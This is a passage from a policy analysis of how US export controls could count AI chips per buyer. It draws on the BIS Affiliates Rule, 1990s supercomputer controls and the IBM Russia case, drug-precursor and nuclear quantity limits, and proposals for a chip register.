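(245 × 0.49) + (35 × 15) = 645 hours,

or about four months of one person's work. The figure leaves out the main cost, which is checking who owns every foreign customer, including the great majority that have no listed owner. Nobody seems to have published an independent estimate of that cost. The low number of expected applications may also mean that BIS thought exporters would drop affected customers instead of applying for licences it would probably refuse.

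### Arguments over the rule

Supporters mainly argue that the rule stops listed companies from escaping restrictions through new subsidiaries, and saves BIS from having to track those subsidiaries down. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called it a "commonsense move" in *Chairman Mast, Colleagues Commend Trump Administration’s Closure of BIS Loophole* (2025). The argument is convincing for ordinary subsidiaries, which cost little to set up.

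McCaul's argument is weaker. In November 2025, while preparing a bill to restore the rule, he complained that listed companies can get around restrictions by changing their names (Fortnam 2025, *Rep. McCaul plans legislation to create '50 percent' Entity List rule*). A company that changes its name is still the same legal entity, so the old standard already covered it. An exporter that searches only for the old name may miss the company, but the Affiliates Rule doesn't solve that problem.

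Like the Treasury's rule, the Affiliates Rule lets an owner keep a subsidiary outside the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent. A stake that size is still a warning sign, though, and BIS can list the company by name. BIS chose 50 percent because exporters already use that figure for Treasury sanctions, and it asked the public whether the threshold should be lower.

Exporters also worry that the new rule makes customers harder to screen. Under the old standard, they could search for a customer's name in the government's screening list and largely rely on the result. The Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that the list would no longer be complete under the new rule, and that checks will be harder where ownership records aren't public. It replies that companies should already be investigating owners to comply with Treasury sanctions. That is a fair answer for a large chipmaker or bank,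 since comparing owners it has already identified with a second list adds little work. It is less helpful to a small exporter that has never needed such checks, or to anyone dealing with private Chinese companies whose owners are hard to trace. Strict liability adds to the risk, because an exporter can be penalized for missing a shareholder even if it checked carefully.

The rule also covers subsidiaries unrelated to the reason for the parent's listing. If BIS lists a conglomerate for its military electronics, the restrictions also apply to its food business. BIS would say that any subsidiary can pass goods to its parent, and that a harmless one can apply for an exclusion. Exclusions require a unanimous vote, so getting one may be slow.

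Both governments have used their rules as leverage in trade talks. Chinese experts quoted in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) urged Washington to stop using new restrictions this way. The article appeared in the Global Times, which belongs to the Chinese Communist Party, and China suspended its own controls in the same deal. Still, BIS wrote in September 2025 that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security, then returned to that standard six weeks later. The US government may have judged that access to rare earths mattered more. A law would be harder to trade away than a regulation, which is one reason for supporters in Congress to want one, but none of their bills appears to have passed.

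### The example group with P on the Entity List

Suppose BIS puts P, the Shanghai parent, on the Entity List, requires a licence for everything under the export regulations and presumes denial. None of the other companies is listed, and no other listed company owns shares in them. If the Affiliates Rule is back in force, the results are:

| Company | Stake counted | Result | H200s ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
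| A | 100 percent, held by P | Same restrictions as P | 30,000 |
| B | 60 percent, held by A | Same restrictions as P | 20,000 |
| C | 40 percent, held by P | Warning sign | 40,000 |
| D | None | Outside the rule | 10,000 |

A and B need licences for H200s anyway because of the headquarters test. The rule would mainly change A's chances of getting one, since A could otherwise apply for case-by-case review under the January 2026 policy. A and B would also need licences for less sensitive goods, such as ordinary servers and software, that they could previously buy freely.

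C is below the 50 percent ownership threshold, although P runs it. The rule therefore doesn't automatically apply P's restrictions to C, but a vendor that learns of P's 40 percent stake and management contract has to investigate whether C's chips are really for P. As with the Treasury's rule, C would be covered if listed parties owned another 10 percent of it.

D is outside the rule, but a vendor still needs a licence to sell chips to D if they are meant for A, because A is then the end user.

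Like the Treasury's rule, the Affiliates Rule determines which companies are under restrictions and doesn't add up their chips. When BIS writes of ownership "in the aggregate", it means adding up percentages of shares. A's 30,000 chips and B's 20,000 would appear in separate applications, and if BIS approved both, the rule wouldn't require it to compare the total of 50,000 with a limit. The rule has no effect on a group with no company on the Entity List. Alibaba itself isn't on the list, so the rule wouldn't help BIS decide which of Alibaba's subsidiaries should share its allowance of 75,000 H200s.

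Parts of the procedure could still serve a quota. An applicant under the Affiliates Rule has to name the buyer's listed owners, give their percentages and explain how it found them. BIS could ask the same about every owner, listed or not, and use the answers to count A's and B's purchases as P's. It could also keep the rule's requirement that a vendor go to BIS before shipping if it can't establish who owns the buyer.

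## Supercomputer export controls in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States restricted computer exports by computing power, much as it does with TPP today, but it applied the limit to each computer instead of each buyer. The Bureau of Export Administration, which became BIS in 2002, required licences for computers rated above a certain number of millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A 1998 PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS.

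### Country tiers and two kinds of buyer

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers, as GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) describes:

| Tier | Countries | Licence needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan and most of Western Europe | No limit |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia | 10,000 MTOPS |
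| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India and Israel | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | 7, including Iran and North Korea | Virtual embargo |

The lower limit in tier 3 also covered buyers involved in developing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Exporters had to work out for themselves which limit applied. This was especially hard in China, where sometimes only the US government had the information to tell civilian and military buyers apart. Because the limit for civilian buyers was higher, a military buyer had a reason to order through a civilian company.

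The tiers depended on where a computer was going, not on who owned the buyer. Hong Kong was in tier 2, so a Chinese company's subsidiary there could buy a more powerful machine without a licence than its parent could. For the example group, the 1996 rules would have worked like this:

| Company | Tier | Most powerful computer without a licence | Number of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7,000 MTOPS | No limit |
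| B | 2 | 10,000 MTOPS | No limit |
| C | 3 | 7,000 MTOPS, or 2,000 if it works for the military | No limit |
| D | 2 | 10,000 MTOPS to keep, 7,000 to resell to A | No limit |

The limit on computing power applied to each machine rather than to a buyer's total, so nobody would have had to decide whether one buyer controlled another. American companies exported 77 high-performance computers to China between January 1996 and September 1997, all without individual licences. Together the computers had about 239,000 MTOPS, 34 times the limit for one civilian machine, but a single civilian buyer could still have bought them all.

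Counting by buyer would have been difficult anyway, because exporters' records often named only the reseller. GAO found that one company collected statements from its resellers instead of the final users, and recorded the purpose of several sales as "resale". Another company's contracts required resellers to identify the final users, so it was possible to get this information.

### Sales to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories

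In 1996 and early 1997, two American computer makers supplied computers to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without the required licences. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reprints the Justice Department's full account of the IBM case.

IBM's Russian subsidiary, IBM East Europe/Asia, began negotiating with the laboratory Arzamas-16 in early 1995, through an agent called Jet InfoSystems. The subsidiary knew that the laboratory did research on nuclear explosives. In February 1996 IBM applied for a US licence to sell the laboratory one RS/6000 computer, which would ship from Germany. The German government refused permission in May.

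Around the same time, the subsidiary began separate talks with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet InfoSystems, about a network of RS/6000 computers joined by a high-speed switch. It arranged for the laboratory's staff to see a similar network at a Japanese government site. In September it sold Ofort 16 computers and two switches for about $1.5 million, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. The equipment reached the laboratory by truck in early October, about a week before the Commerce Department told IBM it wouldn't grant the original licence at that time. An employee of the subsidiary helped install it. Ofort then ordered a seventeenth computer for about $600,000, which left for the laboratory in February 1997.

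The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 to 17 counts, the same as the number of computers. The court imposed the maximum criminal fine of $8.5 million, or $500,000 a count. The Bureau of Export Administration's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998) reports the same fine, along with a civil penalty of $171,000 and a suspended two-year ban on exporting. The fine and civil penalty together were about four times the value of the sales.

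IBM's headquarters may not have known what the machines were really for. The subsidiary had told headquarters they were for oil field research, according to *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). IBM said it had tried to recall the computers, but the reseller refused to cooperate (Acronym Institute, 1998). Russia later moved the 16 networked machines to a civilian computing centre under an agreement with the US Department of Energy (Arms Control Today, *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*).

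Ofort's role was like D's in the example group. A check of its owners might have connected it to Jet InfoSystems, but the subsidiary never applied for a licence for the Ofort orders, so US officials had no application to review. The sales were illegal because of what the seller knew about the end user, and proving that didn't require an ownership test.

The other seller was Silicon Graphics (SGI), a California company. In two shipments in 1996, it sent four Challenge L computers, with upgrades and other equipment, to the nuclear laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, SGI later pleaded guilty to two felony charges and agreed to pay $1 million in criminal fines. SGI also agreed to a $182,000 civil penalty, which covered some unrelated violations as well, and a suspended three-year ban on exports to Russia.

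The bureau didn't state what SGI knew about the laboratory's work, but at least two competitors had seen a need to apply for licences. At almost the same time, the White House refused Hewlett-Packard and IBM licences to export similar computers to the same laboratory, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers*.

### Advance notice and visits after shipment

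Congress responded in November 1997 with new requirements for exports to tier 3 countries. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998), exporters had to give notice of every planned sale of a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the government's arms control agency then reviewed the planned sale. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The exporter had 30 days after shipping to report the end user's name and address. The Commerce Department also had to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, whether or not the sale had required a licence.

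GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999) covers roughly the first year. Exporters sent 938 notices, and the agencies objected to 101. The Commerce Department approved licences for 16 of those and denied 6. It returned the other 79 applications without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. In some cases, the exporter then supplied computers below 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. The department had no system for recognising returned applications that exporters resubmitted, and relied on its licensing officers' memory.

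Nine of the objections concerned buyers that had already received computers without a licence. GAO took this as evidence that the notices worked. The Commerce Department replied that the nine amounted to only 2.61 percent of the earlier unlicensed exports. The reviewers found buyers that exporters had missed, but only after those buyers had received their first computers.

The arms control agency objected to 29 sales to Chinese telecoms users because the users had close ties to the military. The agencies could act on such ties without deciding whether the army owned or controlled the buyer.

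American companies exported 390 computers to tier 3 countries in the first year of the law. Officials completed visits for only one of the 191 computers that went to China, compared with 103 of the 199 that went elsewhere. The Chinese government allowed no visits to machines shipped before June 1998, and most of those that arrived later lacked a Chinese certificate that the visits required.

All 104 completed visits had favourable results. In another case, still unfinished, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. A visit could confirm where a computer was, but inspectors had no computer training for these visits, and officials at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that users could easily hide what they were doing with the computer.

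### Upgrades and clusters

A buyer could make a computer faster after export by adding processors. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) gives the example of a machine that has slots for four processors but ships with one. The exporter could rate its performance with one processor, and the buyer could fill the other three slots later.

Under the 1998 rule, an exporter had to give notice before sending parts only if it knew they would take a previously exported computer past 2,000 MTOPS, and it needed a licence only if it knew they would take the computer past the country's limit. A buyer could therefore avoid both requirements by getting the processors from a second vendor that knew nothing about the first purchase.

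One proposal was to rate every computer as if all its slots were full. This would have caught the four-slot machine, but not a later switch to faster chips. In 1998, US agencies gave GAO no evidence that any country of concern had illegally upgraded an American computer, but with so few visits, they might have missed an upgrade.

Clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together over a network, were a bigger problem. GAO found that by 2000, builders had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with widely available parts, two and a half times the limit for tier 3 at the time. Simple addition suggests that about 170 of the PCs from 1998 would be enough, and none of them needed a licence for China. In practice it would take more, because computers in a cluster lose time dividing up the work and exchanging results. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated that such clusters performed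 up to a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Some problems can't be split up at all, so limits on single machines still had some value.

GAO collected twelve ideas for improving the controls. They included controlling network equipment, which was already on sale worldwide, and monitoring exported computers remotely, which needed the buyer's cooperation. None would have limited the total that one buyer could receive. Such a limit would have directly addressed clusters built from ordinary PCs, but the government would have had to track those PCs through every dealer that sold them.

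### Higher limits and a new measure

The government instead kept raising the limit. For civilian buyers in tier 3, it rose as follows:

| Date | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| Early 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| Early 2002 | 190,000 |

That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling about every 15 months. In August 2000 the government also dropped the separate limit for military buyers.

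Most of the increases followed the speed of mass-market chips. In August 2000, for example, the government expected eight-processor computers with 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so it set the limit just above that speed. It raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS partly because of clusters. According to IT World Canada, the administration made the next increase after concluding that other countries would supply such computers if the United States didn't.

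The idea that the government couldn't control these machines came largely from a 1995 study that Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart of Stanford University wrote for the Commerce and Defense Departments. They argued that a computer is harder to control if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through resellers. GAO objected that they had no empirical evidence for their conclusion that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be uncontrollable by 1997. That is a fair criticism of the number, but the spread of clusters soon supported their general point.

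US allies also wanted looser controls. In 1998, nearly all members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, wanted to end controls on computers below 4,000 MTOPS, according to the Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers*.

In 2006 the United States replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. The old formula counted operations on short numbers, which cheap chips had become good at, and so overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The new measure counts only 64-bit calculations and gives more weight to vector processors, specialised chips that apply one instruction to many numbers at once:

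adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × vector rate + 0.3 × non-vector rate,

with both rates in trillions of operations per second. The limit was 0.75, which a computer with ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion operations per second and one with vector processors at about 0.83 trillion.

The new measure didn't solve the problem of clusters. BIS set the limit high enough to allow for what Chinese builders could already do with ordinary parts, and concentrated on specialised machines. By then the controls affected very few sales, and BIS expected licence applications for these computers to fall by about 90 percent, or six applications in six months.

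### What carries over to AI chips

A single H200 would score about 27 times the old supercomputer limit on the 2006 measure, even with the lower weight of 0.3. But that measure would work poorly for AI because, unlike TPP, it ignores calculations with the short numbers that AI models mostly use. A chipmaker could meet a limit based on it by cutting a chip's 64-bit speed, without making the chip much worse for AI.

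In the 1990s a Chinese laboratory could build a cluster from PCs that anyone could buy. The main difference today is that the basic unit of an AI cluster already needs a licence, even if a company buys only one H200. China's alternatives are weaker chips, smuggled ones and its own, such as Huawei's. But once BIS has approved the H200, the limit of 21,000 TPP per chip doesn't stop a buyer from connecting 100,000 of them. Preventing that would require a limit on the buyer's total, and the rule on linked data centres applies the same reasoning to sites.

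Finished supercomputers also had few suppliers in the 1990s. American companies dominated the market, and GAO counted only three Japanese firms as global competitors. The controls failed because the parts came from so many places. Only two companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the chips BIS has approved for China, so adding up their direct sales is feasible. Counting is harder when server makers and resellers are involved, as in the Ofort case.

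Purchases are also far larger now. American companies exported 3,967 high-performance computers worldwide in the 21 months to September 1997, while BIS approved 75,000 H200s for Alibaba alone. Goodman and his co-authors thought a product might become difficult to track at between 200 and several thousand units. By that standard, the H200 is well beyond control. But a cluster of 75,000 needs a whole data centre, which is much harder to hide than 16 computers on a truck.

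Officials could therefore visit a few dozen data centres instead of thousands of separate buyers and combine the visits with electronic location checks, but they would still need China's permission.

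## Yearly quantity limits for chemicals, nuclear material and low-value goods

The supercomputer rules measured each machine separately, so a buyer could acquire any number of them. Some other controls add up shipments over a month or a year. A few of these cap the total, while others only require a report once it reaches a threshold.

| Rule | What is added | Period | For whom | Who keeps the count |
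|---|---|---|---|---|
| US exception for low-value exports | Dollar value of goods under one control heading | Calendar year | Each consignee | Exporter |
| US general licences for nuclear material | Weight or radioactivity | Calendar year | Each destination country | Not stated, in practice the exporter |
| US drug precursor rules, exports | Weight or volume of one chemical | Calendar month | Each customer of one exporter | Exporter |
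| US drug precursor rules, imports | Weight or volume of one chemical | Calendar month | Each importer, from all suppliers | Importer |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Weight of listed chemicals | Mostly calendar year | Each plant, site and state | Site operators and governments |

### The exception for low-value exports

Companies can export small orders of some controlled goods without a licence under an exception called LVS ("shipments of limited value"). The exception dates from the 1990s and was still in the regulations in March 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *License Exceptions*. It doesn't cover the most powerful AI chips.

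BIS sets a dollar limit for each eligible heading on its control list. In an example from Tucker Arensberg's *The LVS License Exception*, a law firm's guide, the limit is $5,000. The exporter compares this with the value of all the goods under that heading in one order. There is also a yearly ceiling of twelve times the limit for each consignee:

12 × $5,000 = $60,000.

The buyer could therefore place one full-size order every month, or thirty orders of $2,000.

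Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, all shipments to the same ultimate consignee count together, so a buyer can't raise this ceiling by using several freight forwarders. The ceiling also applies to intermediate consignees. If the rule is read literally, twelve unrelated buyers that use the same forwarder would have to share $60,000.

BIS bans splitting orders to get under the limit. An exporter can't split an $8,000 order into two $4,000 orders, but it can deliver an eligible $5,000 order in two parts. Exporters and consignees, alone or together, also may not "structure or adjust orders" to fit the limit.

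The rule doesn't mention affiliates, so two subsidiaries of one parent seem to have separate ceilings, which total $120,000. Each can order up to its ceiling if it needs the goods for its own business, but the parent breaks the ban on structuring orders if it splits a single purchase between them to avoid a licence. An exporter may not be able to tell from the two orders which has happened.

The ceiling covers "the total value of exports" to a consignee and isn't expressly limited to one exporter's sales. But an exporter normally knows only about its own sales, and the exception doesn't require the buyer to certify its purchases from others, which the low-volume exception for AI chips did require.

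### Small amounts of nuclear material

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American exports of nuclear material, permits small shipments under general licences. These are standing permissions that any exporter can use without applying. Most of them combine a limit per shipment with a yearly limit per country:

| Material and destination | Per shipment | Per country per year | Full shipments per year |
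|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium or thorium, most countries | 10 kg | 1,000 kg | 100 |
| Uranium or thorium, restricted countries | 1 kg | 100 kg | 100 |
| Enriched uranium or plutonium, most countries | 0.001 effective kg | 0.1 effective kg | 100 |
| Deuterium, restricted countries | 1 kg | 5 kg | 5 |
| Tritium in dispersed form, approved countries | 1,000 curies | 10,000 curies | 10 |

The uranium and thorium figures come from *General license for the export of source material* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, as of July 2026. They exclude a few isotopes that have their own limits. The yearly limit for most countries falls to 500 kilograms if the material is subject to conditions that Canada attached when supplying it.

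The "effective kilogram" in eCFR's *General license for the export of special nuclear material* adjusts weight for how useful the material is in a weapon, somewhat as TPP adjusts a chip's speed for bit length. For uranium with at least 1 percent of the isotope U-235,

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × (share of U-235)².

Ten kilograms of uranium enriched to 1 percent therefore count as 10 × 0.01² = 0.001 effective kilograms, the same as one gram of pure U-235. Under a limit on plain weight, the ten kilograms would count for ten thousand times as much as the gram.

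As with the country allocations for AI chips, the exporter doesn't have to know who owns its customers, but one customer can use up the allowance of all the others.

The nuclear limits probably apply to each exporter separately. FindLaw's *General license for the export of deuterium* says so explicitly, stating that "No person may export more than 200 kilograms" a year to any one country. Five American exporters could therefore send the same country a tonne a year in total. The uranium licence lacks this phrase, and someone could read its 1,000 kilograms as a total for all exporters, but then no exporter could comply without knowing what its competitors had shipped.

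If the limit is per exporter, a company might try to double its allowance by exporting through a second American company. The licences don't address this. Still, US officials can investigate who owns an American exporter much more easily than who owns a foreign buyer.

The NRC has also counted by site. Samples that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors take at American nuclear facilities have to go abroad for analysis. The NRC's *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material* (2012) exempts these samples up to 5 kilograms of uranium or thorium per facility per year, so a company with three facilities would have three allowances.

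### Monthly totals for drug precursors

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates precursors, which are chemicals with legitimate uses that traffickers also need to make illegal drugs. For many of them, it sets a threshold that applies both to a single transaction and to the total of several in a calendar month. As of June 2026, eCFR's *Maintenance of records* puts the threshold at 1,023 kilograms for acetic anhydride, which is used to make both plastics and heroin, and at 500 grams for piperidine.

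A sale that reaches the threshold is still legal, but it becomes a "regulated transaction", so the seller must identify the buyer and keep a record for two years. An exporter must also notify the DEA, 15 days ahead for a new customer or by the day of shipment for a regular one.

Under DEA's *Guidance on Reporting Cumulative Threshold Transactions*, an exporter keeps a separate total for each chemical it ships to each customer. An importer adds up all it receives of a chemical from every supplier. It can do this because it knows all its suppliers, while an exporter can't see what its customer buys elsewhere.

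Sellers with several branches must have a system to detect customers who split purchases between branches to stay below the threshold, but they have no duty to look for a customer's affiliates. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions relating to listed chemicals* defines a "person" to include any corporation or other legal entity, which suggests that the DEA uses a legal entity test for customers too.

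Some DEA rules don't use the monthly total. For domestic sales of acetone and two other common solvents, only the size of each sale matters. For 22 of the 42 chemicals on the DEA's stricter list, there is no threshold, so every sale is regulated. The DEA moved two cold-medicine ingredients to this group in *Removal of Thresholds for the List I Chemicals Pseudoephedrine and Phenylpropanolamine* (2010). Without a threshold, a buyer gains nothing by splitting an order, but sellers have to record many more harmless sales.

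### Three orders in one month

Suppose M, a plastics maker in Mexico, orders 400 kilograms of acetic anhydride from an American exporter on 3 March and another 400 on 12 March. On 20 March, N, a sister company of M, orders 400 kilograms from the same exporter. The three orders total 1,200 kilograms, which is over the threshold of 1,023, but M's own orders total only 800.

| Third order | Totals to compare with 1,023 kg | Threshold reached? |
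|---|---|---|
| From M itself | M 1,200 | Yes |
| From N, for N's own factory | M 800, N 400 | No |
| From N, buying on M's behalf | M 1,200, if the exporter treats M as the customer | Yes |
| From N, to a different exporter | M 800, N 400 | No |
| From M, but on 1 April | March 800, April 400 | No |

The common parent makes no difference in the second row, because the rule has no ownership test. In the third row, the exporter has to know that N is buying for M. Delivery to M's factory, payment from M's account or an order signed by M's purchasing manager would all be evidence of that.

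The seller's required checks only partly help it find this out. eCFR's *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* requires a seller to check that a business customer exists, verify that a new representative acts for the firm and keep a list of authorised purchasing agents. For a foreign customer, a good-faith search of public sources is enough. A seller might notice that M and N have the same agent, but it doesn't have to ask who owns them.

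The rule is also somewhat circular. The duties to identify the buyer and to report suspicious circumstances apply only to regulated transactions, but the exporter can't tell whether N's order is one until it knows who N is buying for. In practice, the exporter has to record the customer's name from the first small order to keep the monthly total.

Federal law makes it a crime to buy or sell a reportable amount in small units in order to avoid the recordkeeping and reporting requirements. M and N could therefore break the law by arranging the third order for that purpose, even if the exporter had no reason to suspect them. Prosecutors would have to prove that intent, and they may be unable to prosecute foreign companies.

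### Plants, sites and states under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, mostly counts chemicals where companies make or use them. It divides the most important ones into three schedules.

Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons such as sarin and a few close precursors. A state may hold at most one tonne of these in total, for permitted purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. The limit applies to the whole country, so creating new companies doesn't raise it.

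For the other two schedules, large quantities lead to declarations and inspections. A site must declare its activities if at least one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold ranges from 1 kilogram to 1 tonne and covers processing and consumption as well as production. It applies to the previous three years and the year ahead, so one year of low activity doesn't exempt a plant.

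For Schedule 3 chemicals, the 30-tonne declaration threshold applies to each plant, but the 200-tonne inspection threshold applies to the whole site. If two plants on one site each make 25 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, the site doesn't have to declare them. If seven plants each make 31 tonnes, the site total is 217 tonnes and international inspectors can visit.

Companies report to their own government, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In the United States, BIS collects these declarations from industry, so it already has experience counting by site. Governments also declare national totals, including how much they traded with each other country. Because the importing and exporting governments both report the same trade, the OPCW can check one figure against the other, which a single seller's records wouldn't allow.

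Counting by site still requires deciding who controls a plant, because the convention defines a plant site as one or more plants in one place "under one operational control". Neighbouring factories in a chemical park can therefore count as two sites if different companies run them. But inspectors can see who runs a factory by visiting it, without tracing its shareholders.

### The same methods applied to chips

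Suppose D, the reseller in the example group, passes its 10,000 H200s on to C, and that A and C install all their chips in one data centre in Shenzhen under a single operator. If BIS adapted each method to chips, and the vendor knew where they were going, the largest totals would be:

| Method | What counts together | Largest total |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, as for precursor exports | Each company's orders from one vendor | 40,000 (C) |
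| Ultimate consignee, as in the low-value exception | C's orders and the chips D passes on to it | 50,000 |
| Country, as for nuclear material | A, C and D's chips, plus sales to all other Chinese buyers | At least 80,000 |
| Site, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A, C and D's chips in the data centre | 80,000 |

Only the last two totals exceed 75,000, and neither requires deciding whether P controls C. The country total is a poor measure of one group's chips because it includes every rival's chips too. The site total comes closer to measuring concentrated computing power, but the group could reduce it by splitting its chips between two data centres. None of the four totals includes B's 20,000 chips in Malaysia. To include them, BIS would have to link B to the group or show that the data centres work together.

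The customer method takes the least work to run because each vendor uses its own sales records, but it is also the easiest to evade because C could split its orders between Nvidia and AMD. It might be better to follow the precursor rule for imports and have the buyer add up its purchases from all its suppliers. But while the DEA can inspect an American importer's records, BIS would have to make access to C's records a condition of the licence.

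### How the limits worked in practice

The best evidence concerns drug precursors. DEA's 2022 *Chemical Handler's Manual* reports that police seized fewer illegal drug laboratories in the three years after the first precursor law took effect, and attributes this to a smaller supply of methamphetamine. Seizures are an imperfect measure because they also depend on how hard the police look. The manual is more persuasive about how traffickers adapted. When American shipments of chemicals to cocaine-producing countries fell, suppliers elsewhere replaced them. When ephedrine became hard to buy in bulk, traffickers switched to ephedrine tablets, and after Congress regulated those, to pseudoephedrine.

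In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied one of the largest interventions. In 1995, the DEA shut down two suppliers that appear to have provided more than half of the precursors for American methamphetamine. The drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, but the price returned to normal within four months and purity largely recovered within eighteen. Controlling a few sellers can evidently have a large effect when they dominate supply, as Nvidia and AMD do for the approved chips, but the effect doesn't last if buyers can find other sellers.

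Limits on individual buyers had a different weakness, because many people could buy for the same person. Since 2006, US law has limited each person's purchases of pseudoephedrine from shops to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, and shops have to record each customer's identity. Many states later linked the shops' records electronically, so a pharmacy could refuse someone who had already reached the limit elsewhere. GAO found in 2013 that these systems enforced the limit but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories. Groups of people got around the limit by each buying a legal amount and handing it to the same producer.

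In 2016, GAO tested a limit on radioactive material by setting up three sham companies in the United States and applying for licences to hold small amounts. Officials refused two of the companies but licensed the third, which arranged a purchase from one vendor. GAO then altered the licence and arranged a second purchase from another vendor. The combined amount would have put the material in a more dangerous category with stricter security rules. Neither vendor had to check with the regulator whether the licence was genuine or what the company had already ordered. The test concerned domestic licences, not exports.

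There is much less evidence on the other limits. BIS doesn't appear to have published figures on how often exporters exceed the yearly ceiling for low-value goods, and the NRC doesn't appear to have done so for its general licences. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW has repeatedly found that exporting and importing states report different amounts for the same trade, partly because they collect their figures in different ways. The OPCW can use a mismatch to identify which governments to ask about the trade, but a mismatch doesn't show that anyone diverted chemicals.

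## Registers, reports and location checks for keeping the count

Whichever test defines a buyer, someone has to know how many chips that buyer has received, and no single company does. Nvidia and AMD each see only their own sales. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some buy from server makers such as Dell, Lenovo and Super Micro, and others go through a few large distributors, which mostly supply small resellers around the world. Each firm usually knows the next buyer but not the one after that. Only a government could collect all the records, and the US government currently receives only some of them.

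### What BIS receives

BIS learns most when a sale needs a licence, because the application gives the quantity and names the parties. For H200s going to China, applicants must give details about certain end users with ties to China or seven other places, including their ownership, affiliations and intermediaries, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Exports from the United States also create a second record, which the exporter or its freight forwarder files electronically before the goods ship. BIS, the Census Bureau and US customs can all read it. H200s sold to China under the January 2026 policy should always appear in these filings, because even chips made abroad have to enter the United States first, at a 25 percent duty, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

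A server that goes straight from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan never enters the United States, so nobody files a US export record. If the sale doesn't need a licence either, BIS may receive nothing. The same is true of sales between two companies in the United States, such as Nvidia's to Aivres, and of many resales abroad. Until November 2026, D, the Singapore reseller in the example group, could have stocked its warehouse from Taiwan without BIS receiving any documents. Companies like B did need licences, but they also went unnoticed. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* reports a claim that such subsidiaries acquired hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, though nobody has established the number.

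The records BIS receives cover shipments rather than current stocks, so adding them up gives what a company has received over the years, including chips that have since failed or been sold. Avellar and Grunewald note that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. Only data centres with validated end user status have to keep these logs and report to BIS twice a year.

Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps. C4ADS, a US research organisation, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to likely users in China, including universities (C4ADS, 2026). Such research can uncover individual deals after they happen, but it can't produce a running total for each buyer.

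### Telling one vendor about another's customers

Even if BIS had a complete total for every buyer, it couldn't freely publish the figures. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 generally requires BIS to withhold licence information from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that release is in the national interest, and a separate law similarly protects export filings. Congressional committees can obtain licensing records, which is how the figures on H200 approvals became public.

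Nvidia and AMD can each report their sales to BIS, but they would risk an antitrust case if they exchanged customers' names, quantities and prices with each other. BIS therefore has to combine their reports itself.

Even then, its answers can reveal a competitor's sales. Suppose the limit is 75,000 chips and AMD applies to sell 20,000 to a Chinese company. If BIS replies that the company has only 5,000 left, AMD can work out that Nvidia has sold it, or has approval to sell it, 70,000. A plain refusal reveals less, but AMD would still learn that the figure is above 55,000. BIS could avoid most of this by giving the balance to the buyer, which already knows what it has bought. The buyer could then decide how much to order, and vendors would seldom receive refusals that reveal a competitor's sales.

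### A register of chips and reports of resale

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central register of chips by serial number and owner. Each serial number has one owner at a time, so a register avoids the double counting that occurs when several companies report the same chips. The 2,304 Blackwell chips that went from Aivres to Jakarta would remain 2,304 entries, and the owner's name on each would change once. To get a buyer's total, BIS would add the TPP of every chip registered to the buyer and its affiliates, so it would still need a rule for deciding which companies are affiliates.

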